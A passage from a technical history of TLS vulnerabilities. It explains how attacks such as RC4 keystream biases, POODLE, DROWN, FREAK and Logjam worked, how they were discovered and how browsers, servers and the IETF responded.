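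Other libraries had similar trouble. Amazon released a new TLS library, s2n, in June 2015 after three outside security reviews. Martin Albrecht and Paterson soon showed in *Lucky Microseconds* that a variant of Lucky Thirteen worked against s2n, even though the library included a defence against the original attack and added random delays. In 2018 Eyal Ronen, Paterson and Adi Shamir attacked s2n and three other patched libraries whose developers had settled for approximately constant timing. In their main attacks, they monitored the processor's cache from another virtual machine on the same computer. Go's developers never aimed for complete protection. In a change to *crypto/tls*, Benjamin notes that the library "does not promise full countermeasures for Lucky13" and calls the CBC suites in TLS "a disaster".

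In September 2014 the IETF published a simpler remedy, Gutmann's encrypt-then-MAC extension. The browser offers it in its opening message. If the server accepts and chooses a CBC suite, both sides pad and encrypt the data first, then compute the MAC over the ciphertext. The receiver checks the MAC before decrypting, so it rejects an altered record without examining the padding. Canetti and Krawczyk had proved this order secure in 2001. However, the extension required changes at both ends of the connection, and by 2014 anyone who could update both ends could also move to TLS 1.2 and an AEAD suite.

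### RC4's uneven keystream

A quicker way to avoid Lucky Thirteen was to configure servers to prefer RC4. Langley confirmed on his blog, ImperialViolet, that this solved the problem, but he still urged administrators to install the patches because he feared that everyone would otherwise depend on RC4, with no alternative to fall back on. AlFardan and Paterson did not recommend RC4, because the first bytes of its keystream have small biases. Some values occur more often than they should, and TLS uses these bytes instead of discarding them.

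Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir had published the clearest example of a bias in RC4's keystream in 2001. Each keystream byte should take each of its 256 values equally often, but the second byte is 0 about once in 128 keys. If a sender encrypts the same message under 65,536 different keys, the second keystream byte will be 0 about 512 times, and XOR with 0 leaves the plaintext unchanged. The second ciphertext byte will therefore match the second plaintext byte about 512 times and take each other value about 255 times, so an eavesdropper can recover the plaintext byte by picking the most common value.

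This bias does no harm by itself in TLS, since the first 36 bytes of an RC4 keystream usually encrypt the Finished message and its MAC. But in March 2013, a month after Lucky Thirteen, AlFardan and Paterson published further biases with Daniel Bernstein, Bertram Poettering and Jacob Schuldt. In *On the Security of RC4 in TLS*, they measured the distribution of each of the first 256 keystream bytes. An attacker could recover nearly all of the data those bytes encrypted if a browser sent the same data in about 2^32 (4.3 billion) connections.

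Another of the team's attacks targeted cookies further along in the stream. It used biases in pairs of neighbouring bytes, which recur throughout the keystream, so the attacker did not need a new connection for each copy of the cookie. Recovering a 16-character cookie took about 14 billion encryptions. That was far more than Lucky Thirteen needed, but the attacker did not have to be near the server, measure any timing or alter any records. No patch could fix the problem, since the biases are part of the cipher.

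Within two years, attacks on RC4 needed fewer encryptions. In 2015 van der Merwe, Christina Garman and Paterson attacked passwords instead of cookies. Their method combined the keystream biases with data on common passwords, and had good success rates after 2^26, or 67 million, encryptions. The same year Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, in *All Your Biases Belong to Us*, recovered a cookie from 1.2 billion encrypted requests with a success rate of 94%. A script in the victim's browser could generate that traffic in 75 hours.

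The IETF banned RC4 from every version of TLS in February 2015, so browsers must not offer it and servers must not choose it. About 30% of TLS traffic still used RC4 around that time, according to Garman and colleagues. In September 2015, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would remove it from their browsers the following year.

### No comfortable choice before TLS 1.2

In the month of the ban, Sheffer and colleagues wrote that CBC mode with AES and RC4 made up most TLS usage between them, and that researchers had seriously attacked both. Server operators had three kinds of cipher to choose from:

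| Cipher | Versions | What an operator had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| CBC suites | All | Constant-time code on the server against Lucky Thirteen and, in TLS 1.0, record splitting in the browser against BEAST |
| RC4 suites | All up to TLS 1.2 | Keystream biases that no update can remove, and from 2015 a ban |
| AEAD suites such as AES-GCM | TLS 1.2 only | Customers whose software did not support TLS 1.2 |

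AlFardan and Paterson recommended AEAD for the long term. In January 2013, however, more than four years after TLS 1.2 was published, only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported it, and most major browsers did not. After the RC4 ban, a site that still served customers on TLS 1.0 or 1.1 had to use CBC and rely on its TLS library to hide a timing difference of less than a microsecond.

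## POODLE, DROWN and old versions left switched on

In October 2014 Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0. Hardly any connections used that version, but almost all websites accepted it, and an attacker on the network could make browsers use it. In 2016 another team published DROWN, which showed that leaving SSL 2.0 switched on endangered even connections that didn't use it.

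### Servers that broke on new version numbers

When a browser offers a newer version than a server supports, the server should answer with the newest version it does support. This rule lets old servers work with newer browsers.

Many servers handled version negotiation incorrectly. Pettersen (2006), in *Clientside interoperability experiences for the SSL and TLS protocols*, described the failures he had met while developing Opera's TLS code. Some SSL 3.0 servers closed the connection as soon as a browser offered TLS 1.0. Others correctly chose SSL 3.0 but failed a few steps later, because they expected the RSA-encrypted secret to begin with the chosen version instead of the one the browser had first offered. One server copied the browser's version number into its answer, so it would agree to use version 4.0, which did not exist.

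A bug like this does no harm until browsers offer a newer version, so a server's owner had little reason to notice it. The security company Qualys has tested for it since April 2012 in regular scans of about 150,000 popular websites. According to its *TLS Version Intolerance in SSL Pulse* (2016), about 12% of servers at the peak rejected a browser that offered TLS 1.3, and more than 60% rejected one that offered an imaginary TLS 2. Most of these servers were reacting to a second version number, in the record header. The designers of TLS 1.3 then fixed that number at an old value. Even so, 3.2% of servers rejected TLS 1.3 in July 2016.

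The bug was on the server, but users blamed the browser when a site failed to load. Pettersen noted that many of the sites were banks and shops that Opera's customers could not do without. Browser makers therefore added a workaround. If a handshake failed, the browser retried, offering the next older version each time, until a handshake succeeded.

### How an attacker triggers the fallback

A browser cannot tell whether a handshake failed because of a buggy server, a network fault or an attack. Taubert (2016), in *TLS version intolerance*, explains that a man in the middle only has to send the browser an error message or block the server's packets. Suppose the browser and the server both support everything from SSL 3.0 to TLS 1.2:

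| Attempt | Newest version the browser offers | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TLS 1.2 | Blocks the server's answer |
| 2 | TLS 1.1 | Blocks the server's answer |
| 3 | TLS 1.0 | Blocks the server's answer |
| 4 | SSL 3.0 | Lets everything through |

The Finished messages are meant to detect a downgrade, but they do not detect this one. They cover only the handshake in which they are sent, and the first three handshakes end before these messages are sent. In the fourth, the browser itself offers SSL 3.0 as its newest version and the attacker changes nothing, so both sides have the same record of the messages. The version number inside the RSA-encrypted secret does not reveal the downgrade either, because it matches the version the browser offered in that handshake.

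Pettersen warned in 2006 that the workaround effectively disabled the protection against version rollback. He thought this probably did not reduce security while SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 relied on the same methods, but he was more worried about future versions. Langley repeated the warning on ImperialViolet in 2011, on the day of the BEAST demonstration.

### One cookie byte in 256 tries

SSL 3.0 and TLS differed slightly more than Pettersen assumed. TLS specifies the value of every padding byte, while SSL 3.0 specifies only the last, which gives the padding's length. The MAC does not cover the padding, so an SSL 3.0 server cannot detect changes to the other padding bytes.

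Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, turned this into a way to steal cookies. POODLE stands for "Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption". The attack is easiest when the padding fills a whole block. With 16-byte blocks, the last plaintext block P_n is then 15 filler bytes of any value, followed by a byte with the value 15.

As in BEAST, the attacker is a man in the middle who also runs a script in the victim's browser. Once the connection has fallen back to SSL 3.0, the attack works as follows:

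1. The script makes the browser send a request to the shop. It chooses the length of the path so that the first unknown byte of the cookie is the last byte of a block, P_i. It chooses the length of the request's body so that the padding fills the final block.
2. The attacker intercepts the record, replaces the final ciphertext block C_n with a copy of C_i, and sends it on to the server.
3. The server decrypts the copied block, reads its last byte as the padding length and removes the padding.
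4. If that byte happens to be 15, the server discards the whole block. Everything in front of it is unchanged, so the MAC is correct and the server accepts the request.
5. If the byte has any other value, the server rejects the record. Either the padding length is impossible, or the server removes too little and looks for the MAC in the wrong place.

In CBC mode, the server XORs the decrypted block with the ciphertext block in front of it, which is now C_(n-1) instead of C_(i-1). It accepts the record when the last byte of

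D(C_i) XOR C_(n-1)

is 15. The last byte of D(C_i) equals the last byte of P_i XOR C_(i-1), because that is how the browser encrypted it. The attacker can therefore solve for the cookie byte:

last byte of P_i = 15 XOR last byte of C_(n-1) XOR last byte of C_(i-1)

Both ciphertext bytes on the right are visible on the network.

Take the cookie "SID=31d4d96e407aad42" again, and suppose that P_i contains "1" from the end of the request line, a two-byte line break and "Cookie: SID=3". The character "3" has the hexadecimal code 33, and 15 is 0F. The ciphertext values in this table are invented:

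| Last byte of | A rejected try | An accepted try |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie block P_i, unknown to the attacker | 33 | 33 |
| C_(i-1), the block before it | A1 | 5A |
| D(C_i), the XOR of the two | 92 | 69 |
| C_(n-1), the block before the padding | 4E | 66 |
| Result the server reads as the padding length | DC | 0F |

When the server accepts a try, the attacker calculates 0F XOR 66 XOR 5A = 33 and knows that the cookie's value begins with "3". The ciphertext differs in every request, so each try has a new 1 in 256 chance of success, and recovering a byte takes 256 requests on average.

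To get the next byte, the script makes the path one character shorter and the body one character longer. This moves the cookie one byte closer to the start of the record without changing the record's length. Recovering all sixteen characters of this cookie takes about 4,096 requests.

The attacker also has to find the right initial lengths. The script requests "/", "/A", "/AA" and so on until the encrypted record grows by a block, which means the padding now fills a whole block. This takes at most 16 requests.

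POODLE is easier to carry out than the earlier attacks on CBC mode. It needs neither the browser plugin that BEAST relied on nor the precise timing measurements that Lucky Thirteen required. The attacker only has to see whether the server accepts a record or closes the connection.

The same trick almost never works against a server that checks TLS padding properly, because all 16 bytes of the substituted block would have to decrypt to the right value. Langley put the odds at 1 in 2^128, or 1 in 2^64 with 8-byte blocks, in *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (ImperialViolet, 2014).

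### The same block replacement in 2003

Möller had described the central step eleven years earlier. In November 2003 the TLS working group was discussing a draft of TLS 1.1 that included an explicit instruction for receivers to check the padding. Wagner asked whether it was safe to skip the check. Möller replied on 5 November with several attacks that skipping it would allow, and OpenSSL later reproduced his message.

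In one example, the cipher uses 8-byte blocks and the record's last block is all padding, made up of eight bytes with the value 07. A receiver that does not check the filler accepts any final block that ends in 07. The attacker can therefore replace the last ciphertext block with an earlier one from the same connection and see whether the receiver accepts the record. If it does, the attacker knows the last byte of the earlier plaintext block.

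POODLE uses the same replacement and the same equation. The 2003 message presents the method as a way to confirm a guess about one byte, but does not explain how to make a victim send the same secret hundreds of times or how to move each byte of it to the end of a block. BEAST supplied both techniques in 2011, and Möller and colleagues credit it.

In a summary on the OpenSSL site, last updated in May 2004, Möller called the weakness in SSL 3.0 "intrinsic to the protocol", but wrote that protections against version rollback meant an attacker could not easily force two parties to use SSL 3.0 if both supported TLS 1.0. This was correct about the handshake, but didn't cover what browsers did when a handshake failed. POODLE combined the padding flaw with the browser fallback, which had both been described publicly, in separate documents, by 2006.

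### A signal for retries

Möller and Langley had designed a repair for the fallback before POODLE. A browser that retries with an older version adds TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, a signal rather than a real suite, to its list of cipher suites. This value indicates that the browser supports a newer version and is offering the older one only because an earlier attempt failed. If the server also supports a newer version, the fallback was unnecessary, and the server ends the handshake with an inappropriate_fallback alert.

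Putting the signal in the cipher list made it compatible with old servers, which should ignore suites they do not recognise. It also let the Finished messages protect the signal. If a man in the middle deletes it, the browser and server have different records of the handshake and the connection fails, unless the attacker can break the key exchange in time to forge those messages.

Chrome and Google's servers had used the signal since February 2014, so POODLE did not work on connections between them. The IETF published it as a standard in April 2015, in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* by Moeller (the IETF's spelling of Möller) and Langley (2015). They stressed that servers still needed to handle version numbers correctly.

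The signal could also cause failures. Suppose an operator has updated only some of a site's machines to TLS 1.2. A browser might reach an old machine that breaks on the new version number, then retry with the signal and reach an updated machine, which rejects the connection. Moeller and Langley told operators to update the software on every machine before switching on the new version.

The signal's main weakness was that both ends had to support it. Taubert expected common web servers to add it fairly soon, but thought that makers of routers and load balancers (devices that distribute a site's traffic over several machines) might not. A server with old software would keep ignoring the signal and accepting SSL 3.0.

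### Removing SSL 3.0

The sure remedy was to disable SSL 3.0. Möller and colleagues wrote that there was "no reasonable workaround" for its CBC suites, and its only other cipher was RC4, which had its own weaknesses.

Langley mentioned a workaround in his post on the day of the announcement. Håvard Molland's idea was to split records so that the last block always contained at least six fixed bytes, which a substituted block would hardly ever match. The standard allowed this, but it had also allowed the record splitting that browsers used against BEAST, and deploying that had been "very painful". Langley expected the workaround to break more websites and decided to spend his time on removing the fallback. He also pointed out on ImperialViolet that an attacker might aim POODLE at the server's replies, which a change to the browser's records would not protect.

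According to Mozilla's *The POODLE Attack and the End of SSL 3.0* (2014), Firefox still used SSL 3.0 for about 0.3% of its encrypted connections, or millions a day. About 0.42% of the million most popular domains depended on it in some way, usually because of a single subdomain. Some sites also kept it for visitors with Internet Explorer 6, which had TLS 1.0 turned off by default.

Browser makers accepted that loss quickly. Chrome 39 stopped falling back to SSL 3.0 on 18 November 2014, five weeks after the announcement, and Google planned to remove SSL 3.0 completely in Chrome 40. Firefox 34 dropped it on 1 December. Fallbacks between TLS versions lasted longer, but Firefox 37 and Chrome 50 had none.

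A reader of Mozilla's announcement complained that installing TLS 1.2 on a server was useless if browsers bypassed the feature that was supposed to protect it. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that browsers "were just doing what they had to to keep users happy", because so many servers were badly configured. The complaint is fair on security grounds, since the workaround exposed users of correct servers for the sake of faulty ones. But if one browser maker had dropped the workaround on its own, it would have lost users to competitors whose browsers still opened the same sites.

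### TLS servers that never checked

Switching off SSL 3.0 was not enough to stop POODLE. Every valid TLS padding is also valid in SSL 3.0, so a programmer could reuse an SSL 3.0 decoding routine for TLS and never notice a problem in normal use. The routine would not check the filler bytes, so POODLE would work against it. Möller's 2004 summary had already mentioned reports of TLS 1.0 software that skipped the check.

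After POODLE, Brian Smith pointed out on the TLS mailing list that old versions of NSS, Mozilla's TLS library, had this bug. Langley suspected there were more cases and wrote a scanner, which found several major sites with the bug, as he reported in ImperialViolet's *The POODLE bites again* (2014). One of them used an F5 load balancer, and he told the company on 21 October. Some of the other sites were not F5 customers, which led him to a second manufacturer, A10. He emailed several people there on 30 October but got no answer, and he didn't find the right person until 13 November. Pettersen had meanwhile discovered the problem independently.

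Langley published the bug on 8 December, when both companies had patches ready. An update to his post lists Fortinet, Cisco, IBM and Juniper as other companies whose products might have it. Qualys' *Poodle Bites TLS* (2014) estimated that about 10% of servers were vulnerable. The attack on them was slightly easier than the original because the attacker did not have to force a downgrade. It worked on TLS 1.2 connections that used a CBC suite.

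This version of POODLE exploited an implementation bug, which a server update could fix. But if the MAC had covered the padding, a server that didn't check the padding bytes would still have rejected the altered record.

### DROWN

Wagner and Schneier expected in 1996 that their attacks on SSL 2.0 would stop mattering once servers no longer accepted it. Twenty years later, a scan of 36 million HTTPS servers found that 6 million (17%) still accepted it. Most modern browsers could not use SSL 2.0, so leaving it on seemed harmless. For email, it even seemed useful. Aviram and colleagues summarise the usual view in their conference slides as "SSLv2 is better than plaintext", since many mail servers send messages unencrypted if they cannot agree on a version.

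*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel et al., 2016) showed that an attacker could use a server's support for SSL 2.0 to decrypt other people's TLS connections. The attack works even if the victim's browser never uses SSL 2.0, as long as the TLS connection uses RSA key exchange with a key that some server also uses for SSL 2.0.

DROWN builds on Bleichenbacher's attack, in which the attacker sends a server many altered copies of a recorded RSA-encrypted message and gradually works out the original by learning which copies decrypt to the right format.

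In SSL 2.0 the usual defence, continuing with a random secret, gave the attacker the very information it was supposed to hide:

1. The attacker alters a recorded RSA message, sends it to the SSL 2.0 server and picks an export-grade suite. Only 40 bits of the key are secret in such a suite, and the rest travels unencrypted.
2. The server replies at once with a message encrypted under the new key, without waiting for proof that the other side knows the secret. A TLS server would wait.
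3. The attacker tries all 2^40 possible keys, about a trillion, until one decrypts the reply.
4. The attacker sends the same RSA message again. If the same 40 bits work, the server really did decrypt them from the message, so its format was right. If they do not, the server made up a new random secret each time, so the format was wrong.

The third step would be infeasible without export suites. The US had long since relaxed the rules that led to these suites, but the software still included them.

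For a typical 2048-bit RSA key, the attacker records about 1,000 TLS sessions, makes about 40,000 connections to the SSL 2.0 server and can then decrypt one of the recorded sessions, which can contain a password or a login cookie. Aviram and colleagues did the computation needed for the attack on computers rented from Amazon in under eight hours for $440. The attack does not reveal the server's private key, so the attacker must repeat the work for each additional session.

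A bug in OpenSSL greatly reduced the computation needed for the attack. The bug had been in the code since at least 1998, and the developers unknowingly removed it in March 2015 while fixing something else.

| | Any server with SSL 2.0 and export suites | Servers with the OpenSSL bug |
|---|---|---|
| TLS sessions needed | About 1,000, recorded | About 100, triggered by a script |
| Connections to the SSL 2.0 server | About 40,000 | About 27,000 |
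| Computing time | Under 8 hours on 200 rented machines | Under a minute on one workstation |
| HTTPS servers exposed | 33% | 26% |

At that speed an attacker could break the key exchange before the browser timed out, and so take over a live connection. The attacker could also make the browser use RSA key exchange with a server that normally preferred Diffie-Hellman.

The share of exposed servers was almost twice the share that accepted SSL 2.0, because organisations often use one RSA key on several machines. A shop's carefully configured web server could still be vulnerable if its mail server used the same key and accepted SSL 2.0. Of the mail servers that answered on port 25, the standard port for relaying email, 28% accepted SSL 2.0. Among HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust, 22% were exposed.

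Some administrators had tried to switch SSL 2.0 off. In 2010 OpenSSL's developers removed its cipher suites from the default list but left the protocol in place. Aviram and colleagues discovered that a client could still request one of the removed suites and the server would use it. Ordinary software never did this, so SSL 2.0 looked disabled. After their report, OpenSSL's developers changed the code so that no configuration would leave a server vulnerable to DROWN.

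Export rules had weakened three kinds of cryptography in SSL and TLS. In 2015, FREAK exploited 512-bit RSA and Logjam exploited 512-bit Diffie-Hellman. Aviram and colleagues note that DROWN exploited the remaining kind, the 40-bit ciphers.

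## FREAK, Logjam and export-grade keys

FREAK and Logjam exploited the 512-bit keys of the export-grade suites. Until the US government relaxed its rules in 2000, companies could export encryption software only if its keys were weak, so SSL and TLS 1.0 included suites that limited RSA keys and Diffie-Hellman primes to 512 bits. An American server could use strong suites with American customers and weak ones with customers abroad. TLS 1.1 dropped the export suites in 2006, but TLS libraries kept the code, and many servers went on accepting these suites to support old software.

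Few people worried about this before 2015, and Matthew Green lists the reasons in *Attack of the week*: modern browsers did not offer export suites, hardly any servers seemed to accept them, and an attacker would have to break a new key for every connection. FREAK, announced on 3 March 2015, proved all three assumptions wrong, and Logjam followed in May.

### How a library keeps track of the handshake

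A TLS library has to know at every point which messages it may accept next. The part of the code that does this is a state machine. It records how far the handshake has got, and each permitted message moves it on to the next state. The correct order depends on the key exchange. After its hello message, a server that doesn't ask for a client certificate sends the following:

| Key exchange | Messages from the server |
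|---|---|
| Ordinary RSA | Certificate, "hello done" |
| Export RSA | Certificate, temporary RSA key, "hello done" |
| Diffie-Hellman | Certificate, Diffie-Hellman values, "hello done" |

The temporary RSA key and the Diffie-Hellman values both travel in a message called ServerKeyExchange.

The TLS standard lists the message sequence for each kind of handshake but does not define one state machine that covers them all. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, explain the mistakes programmers make when they build one themselves. Suppose a library already handles ordinary RSA. The easy way to support the other two handshakes in the table is to make ServerKeyExchange optional. The library then works with every correct server, but it also accepts a ServerKeyExchange message in an ordinary RSA handshake, where no server should send one.

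The Finished messages cover the whole handshake, but they may not expose an unexpected message that an intruder has added. The keys that protect the Finished messages come from the key exchange, which the unexpected message may have weakened.

### Sending messages in the wrong order

Beurdouche and colleagues tested libraries for such mistakes with a tool called FlexTLS, which could send well-formed TLS messages in any order. They built it on miTLS, a library whose authors had proved that its code followed the protocol. To generate test sequences, they started from valid handshakes and changed them in three ways:

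- They left out a required message.
- They switched from one kind of handshake to another partway through.
- They repeated an earlier message.

A correct library rejects the first out-of-place message. When a library accepted it, the researchers read the source code to find out why. They had also tried random message sequences, but those results took longer to interpret.

| Library | Wrong sequences accepted as client | Wrong sequences accepted as server |
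|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS | 0 of 83 | 2 of 94 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 3 of 83 | 6 of 94 |
| SecureTransport (Apple) | 3 of 83 | Not tested |
| NSS (Mozilla) | 9 of 83 | Not tested |
| Java | 6 of 71 | 46 of 94 |
| CyaSSL | 19 of 41 | 20 of 47 |
| Mono | 32 of 35 | 34 of 38 |

Many of these bugs were harmless on their own. Even so, Beurdouche and colleagues found serious flaws in six of the eight libraries they tested, and none in miTLS, which was one of the eight. They turned the flaws into ten practical attacks, eight of which let an attacker impersonate a server or a user.

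The attack on Java needed no cryptography. When a Java program tried to connect to PayPal, an attacker on the network could answer with PayPal's certificate, which anyone can download, and then skip to the Finished message. The program had not yet agreed on a master secret, so it checked that message against an empty one, which the attacker could also use. It then accepted unencrypted data as if PayPal had sent it. The attacker also had to leave out the change-cipher-spec message. Wagner and Schneier had described an attack that used the same omission in 1996.

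### FREAK

A test that switched from one handshake to another partway through revealed the bug behind FREAK. The server agreed to ordinary RSA and sent its certificate, but then sent a ServerKeyExchange message as if the two sides had chosen export RSA. Clients built on OpenSSL, SecureTransport and Mono accepted the message and used the key inside it.

An attacker could exploit this against any server that still accepted export RSA:

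1. The browser offers ordinary RSA suites. The attacker replaces them with an export RSA suite and passes the message on.
2. The server agrees to export RSA. The attacker changes its answer to ordinary RSA before the browser sees it.
3. The server sends its certificate, followed by a temporary 512-bit RSA key that it has signed with its long-term key. The attacker forwards both unchanged.
4. The browser should stop here, because ordinary RSA involves no temporary key. Instead, it checks the signature, finds it correct and replaces the strong key from the certificate with the 512-bit one.
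5. The browser encrypts the premaster secret with the 512-bit key and sends it.
6. The attacker, who has factored that key, decrypts the premaster secret, derives the connection keys and forges the server's Finished message.

From then on, the attacker can read everything the browser sends and reply as the server. The certificate and signature that the browser checked are both genuine. The signature covers the temporary key and the random values from both hello messages, but not the chosen suite, so it is valid whichever suite the browser was told to use.

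### A key for $104

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor N can work out the private key. Researchers first factored a 512-bit N in 1999. For FREAK, Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored 512-bit keys on 75 computers rented from Amazon. Each key took about 7.5 hours and cost $104.

Factoring the key took 7.5 hours, which is longer than a browser will wait for a handshake, but the attacker could do it in advance. Generating a new RSA key takes computation, so many servers made one temporary key and reused it. Apache's TLS module, mod_ssl, created its export key when the server started and kept it until the server stopped, typically a matter of days according to Beurdouche and colleagues. An attacker could connect once to collect the key, factor it overnight and then use it against every visitor with a vulnerable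 browser whose traffic the attacker could intercept.

The number of servers that still accepted export RSA surprised the researchers. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet daily after the announcement:

| Servers that accepted export RSA | 3 March 2015 | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates | 36.7% | 6.5% |
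| All HTTPS servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| HTTPS servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

Green wrote that most of the affected sites with trusted certificates appeared to belong to content distribution networks such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for many customers. That probably explains the fall in the top row, since a few companies could fix many servers at once. The popular domains improved much more slowly.

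The sites at risk included those of the White House, the US tax authority and the FBI's tip line. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the website of the National Security Agency (NSA), which Green blames for the export rules, by showing visitors an altered version of the site. Akamai ran that site, so the attack did not involve the NSA's own machines.

Within days of the first reports, Durumeric and colleagues added Internet Explorer, several versions of Chrome and the BlackBerry browser to the list of vulnerable browsers. Firefox and Chrome on Windows were safe, but some antivirus programs and adware exposed users of those browsers by intercepting their TLS connections with vulnerable code.

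FREAK was easier to stop than most earlier attacks because it could be blocked at either end, either by browsers rejecting the unexpected message or by servers disabling export RSA. OpenSSL had released its patch in January 2015, with little publicity, and most browser makers had updates ready by 10 March. Partly as a result of this work, the state machine was rewritten from scratch in OpenSSL's next major version, 1.1.0.

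### Logjam and the unsigned suite

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes Logjam, an attack on Diffie-Hellman that works even if the browser and server both follow the standard exactly. Every message arrives in the right order, so tests like those that exposed FREAK would not have found the attack.

In an ordinary Diffie-Hellman handshake, the server signs its values as follows, where p is the prime, g the base and b the server's secret exponent:

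signature over (client random, server random, p, g, g^b mod p)

An export handshake uses a message of exactly the same form. The only difference is that p has at most 512 bits. Nothing in the signed data names the suite, so a man in the middle can pass off an export message as an ordinary one:

1. The browser offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman suites. The attacker replaces them with an export Diffie-Hellman suite.
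2. The server agrees to the export suite. The attacker changes its answer to an ordinary Diffie-Hellman suite.
3. The server sends a 512-bit prime with g, g^b mod p and its signature. The attacker forwards the message unchanged.
4. The browser verifies the signature, accepts the short prime and returns its own value, g^a mod p.
5. The attacker works out b from g^b mod p, computes the shared secret g^(ab) mod p and derives the connection keys.
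6. The attacker sends the browser a forged Finished message and takes over the connection.

The browser does not detect the tampering when it checks the Finished message, because it receives the attacker's forgery instead of the server's real message, and the forgery matches the browser's own record of the handshake.

Finding b from g^b mod p is called computing a discrete logarithm. For a single target, this is harder than factoring an RSA number of the same length. However, most of the work depends only on p, and many servers used the same primes.

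### One long computation per prime

A small example shows how an attacker can prepare for a prime before seeing any connection that uses it. Take p = 107 and g = 2. Powers of 2 modulo 107 repeat after 106 steps, so exponents that differ by 106 are equivalent. The attacker first looks for powers of 2 that, modulo 107, are products of small primes:

2^45 = 28 = 2 × 2 × 7

2^7 = 21 = 3 × 7

2^11 = 15 = 3 × 5

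The top line gives 7 = 2^43, because the two factors of 2 account for two of the 45 steps. Putting that into the second line gives 3 = 2^(7-43) = 2^(-36), which equals 2^70. The last line then gives 5 = 2^(11-70) = 2^(-59), or 2^47. The attacker keeps these three exponents.

A server sends the value 91, and the attacker needs the b for which 2^b = 91 modulo 107. The factors of 91 are 7 and 13, and the attacker has no stored exponent for 13. Doubling 91 gives 182, which is 75 modulo 107, and 75 = 3 × 5 × 5. The stored exponents for these factors add up to 70 + 47 + 47 = 164, which is 58 modulo 106. Doubling added 1 to the exponent, so b = 57.

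If the next connection uses 61, the attacker doubles it to get 122, which is 15 modulo 107. The exponent of 15 is 70 + 47 = 117, which is 11 modulo 106, so b = 10. The attacker doesn't have to repeat any of the preparation.

The number field sieve, the fastest known method for primes of this kind, follows the same plan with more complicated arithmetic. Adrian and colleagues ran it on the two most common 512-bit primes, using between 2,000 and 3,000 processor cores for the early stages:

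| Stage | In the small example | With a 512-bit prime |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection: choose a number system to work in | Not needed | 3 hours |
| Sieving: collect products of small primes | Three equations | 15 hours, 28 million different equations |
| Linear algebra: solve for the exponents | Exponents of 3, 5 and 7 | 120 hours, a grid with 2.2 million rows |
| Descent: find b for one connection | Doubling 91 | About 70 seconds |

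Only the descent requires the server's public value, so the other stages can be done in advance. Those stages took about a week per prime in 2015, and better software and hardware later cut this to about two days.

The researchers deliberately sieved for longer than necessary. The extra sieving gave them more known exponents, which made the descent faster, and shrank the linear algebra, which is harder to spread over many machines.

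An attacker can't reuse work in this way against RSA, because each RSA key has its own N. Factoring one 512-bit key would take about four days on the computer that performed the descent in about a minute.

### Two primes for most of the web

In March 2015, 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains accepted export Diffie-Hellman. Of these, 82% used the same 512-bit prime, which was hard-coded into many versions of Apache. Another 10% used mod_ssl's default prime, and the remaining 8% used 463 other primes between them. Two weeks of preparation for the two most common primes was therefore enough to attack more than 92% of the vulnerable sites.

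Administrators had little reason to generate their own primes. Producing suitable ones takes a lot of computation, and reusing a prime does no obvious harm if it is long enough. Cryptographers knew that an attacker could do most of the work of an attack in advance, but according to Adrian and colleagues, the people who built and ran systems seem not to have known this. Many cryptographers did not realise how few primes the internet depended on.

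A descent of 70 seconds is still too slow for most browsers, which give up on a handshake sooner. The researchers listed several ways around this:

- Programs such as curl and git, which fetch data without a browser, wait for a long time or indefinitely.
- Browsers ignore TLS warning alerts but restart their timers when they receive one. By sending such alerts, the researchers could keep Firefox waiting for as long as they liked.
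- Some servers reused b. Microsoft's TLS library kept it for two hours, so an attacker could compute it from one connection and use it in later ones.
- Browsers with False Start sent their first request early. An attacker could record it, let the connection fail and decrypt the recording later.

False Start was especially useful to an attacker who wanted a login cookie, because the browser's first request usually contains it. Chrome, Firefox and Internet Explorer used False Start with Diffie-Hellman.

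### The gap from 1996

Logjam closely resembles the key-exchange rollback that Wagner and Schneier described in 1996. In both attacks, a man in the middle edits the two hello messages, and the browser misreads the server's signed values because the signature does not cover the cipher suite.

| | 1996 rollback | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| What the server signs | Diffie-Hellman values | Export Diffie-Hellman values |
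| What the browser takes them for | A temporary RSA key | Ordinary Diffie-Hellman values |
| How the attacker finds the secret | Takes a root modulo a prime, which is easy at any length | Computes a discrete logarithm, which is feasible only for short primes |
| What a careful browser could check | The number and length of the fields | The length of the prime |

The older attack was more powerful because it did not require weak keys. But the length check that protected Netscape's reference code from it does not stop Logjam, because export and ordinary Diffie-Hellman key-exchange messages have the same fields. Both attacks would have failed if the server's signature had covered the name of the cipher suite.

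Wagner and Schneier had also recommended in 1996 that browsers accept Diffie-Hellman primes only from a fixed public list of safe values. They were worried about servers choosing primes with hidden weaknesses, but a list without 512-bit primes would also have blocked Logjam. In February 2015, three months before Logjam, Sheffer and colleagues cited a 2012 attack in the IETF's summary of known attacks that also confused one kind of key exchange with another. They wrote that predefined Diffie-Hellman values would help, and regretted that TLS did not require clients to verify the values they received.

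### How far the standard was to blame

Paterson and van der Merwe defend the IETF. In the thesis chapter based on their joint paper, van der Merwe writes that for FREAK and Logjam "the standardisation process cannot be faulted", because TLS 1.1 and 1.2 had removed the export suites. She attributes the attacks to poor choices by the people who implemented TLS.

For FREAK, this is largely convincing. No browser should have accepted a temporary key in an ordinary RSA handshake, and no server needed export RSA in 2015. But the standard left each library's programmers to work out how to combine the message sequences, and several made the same mistake. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) classes FREAK as a protocol bug in SSL 3.0 and an implementation bug in TLS 1.0. It also notes that the export and ordinary suites each worked correctly on their own, and that the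 attack came from combining them.

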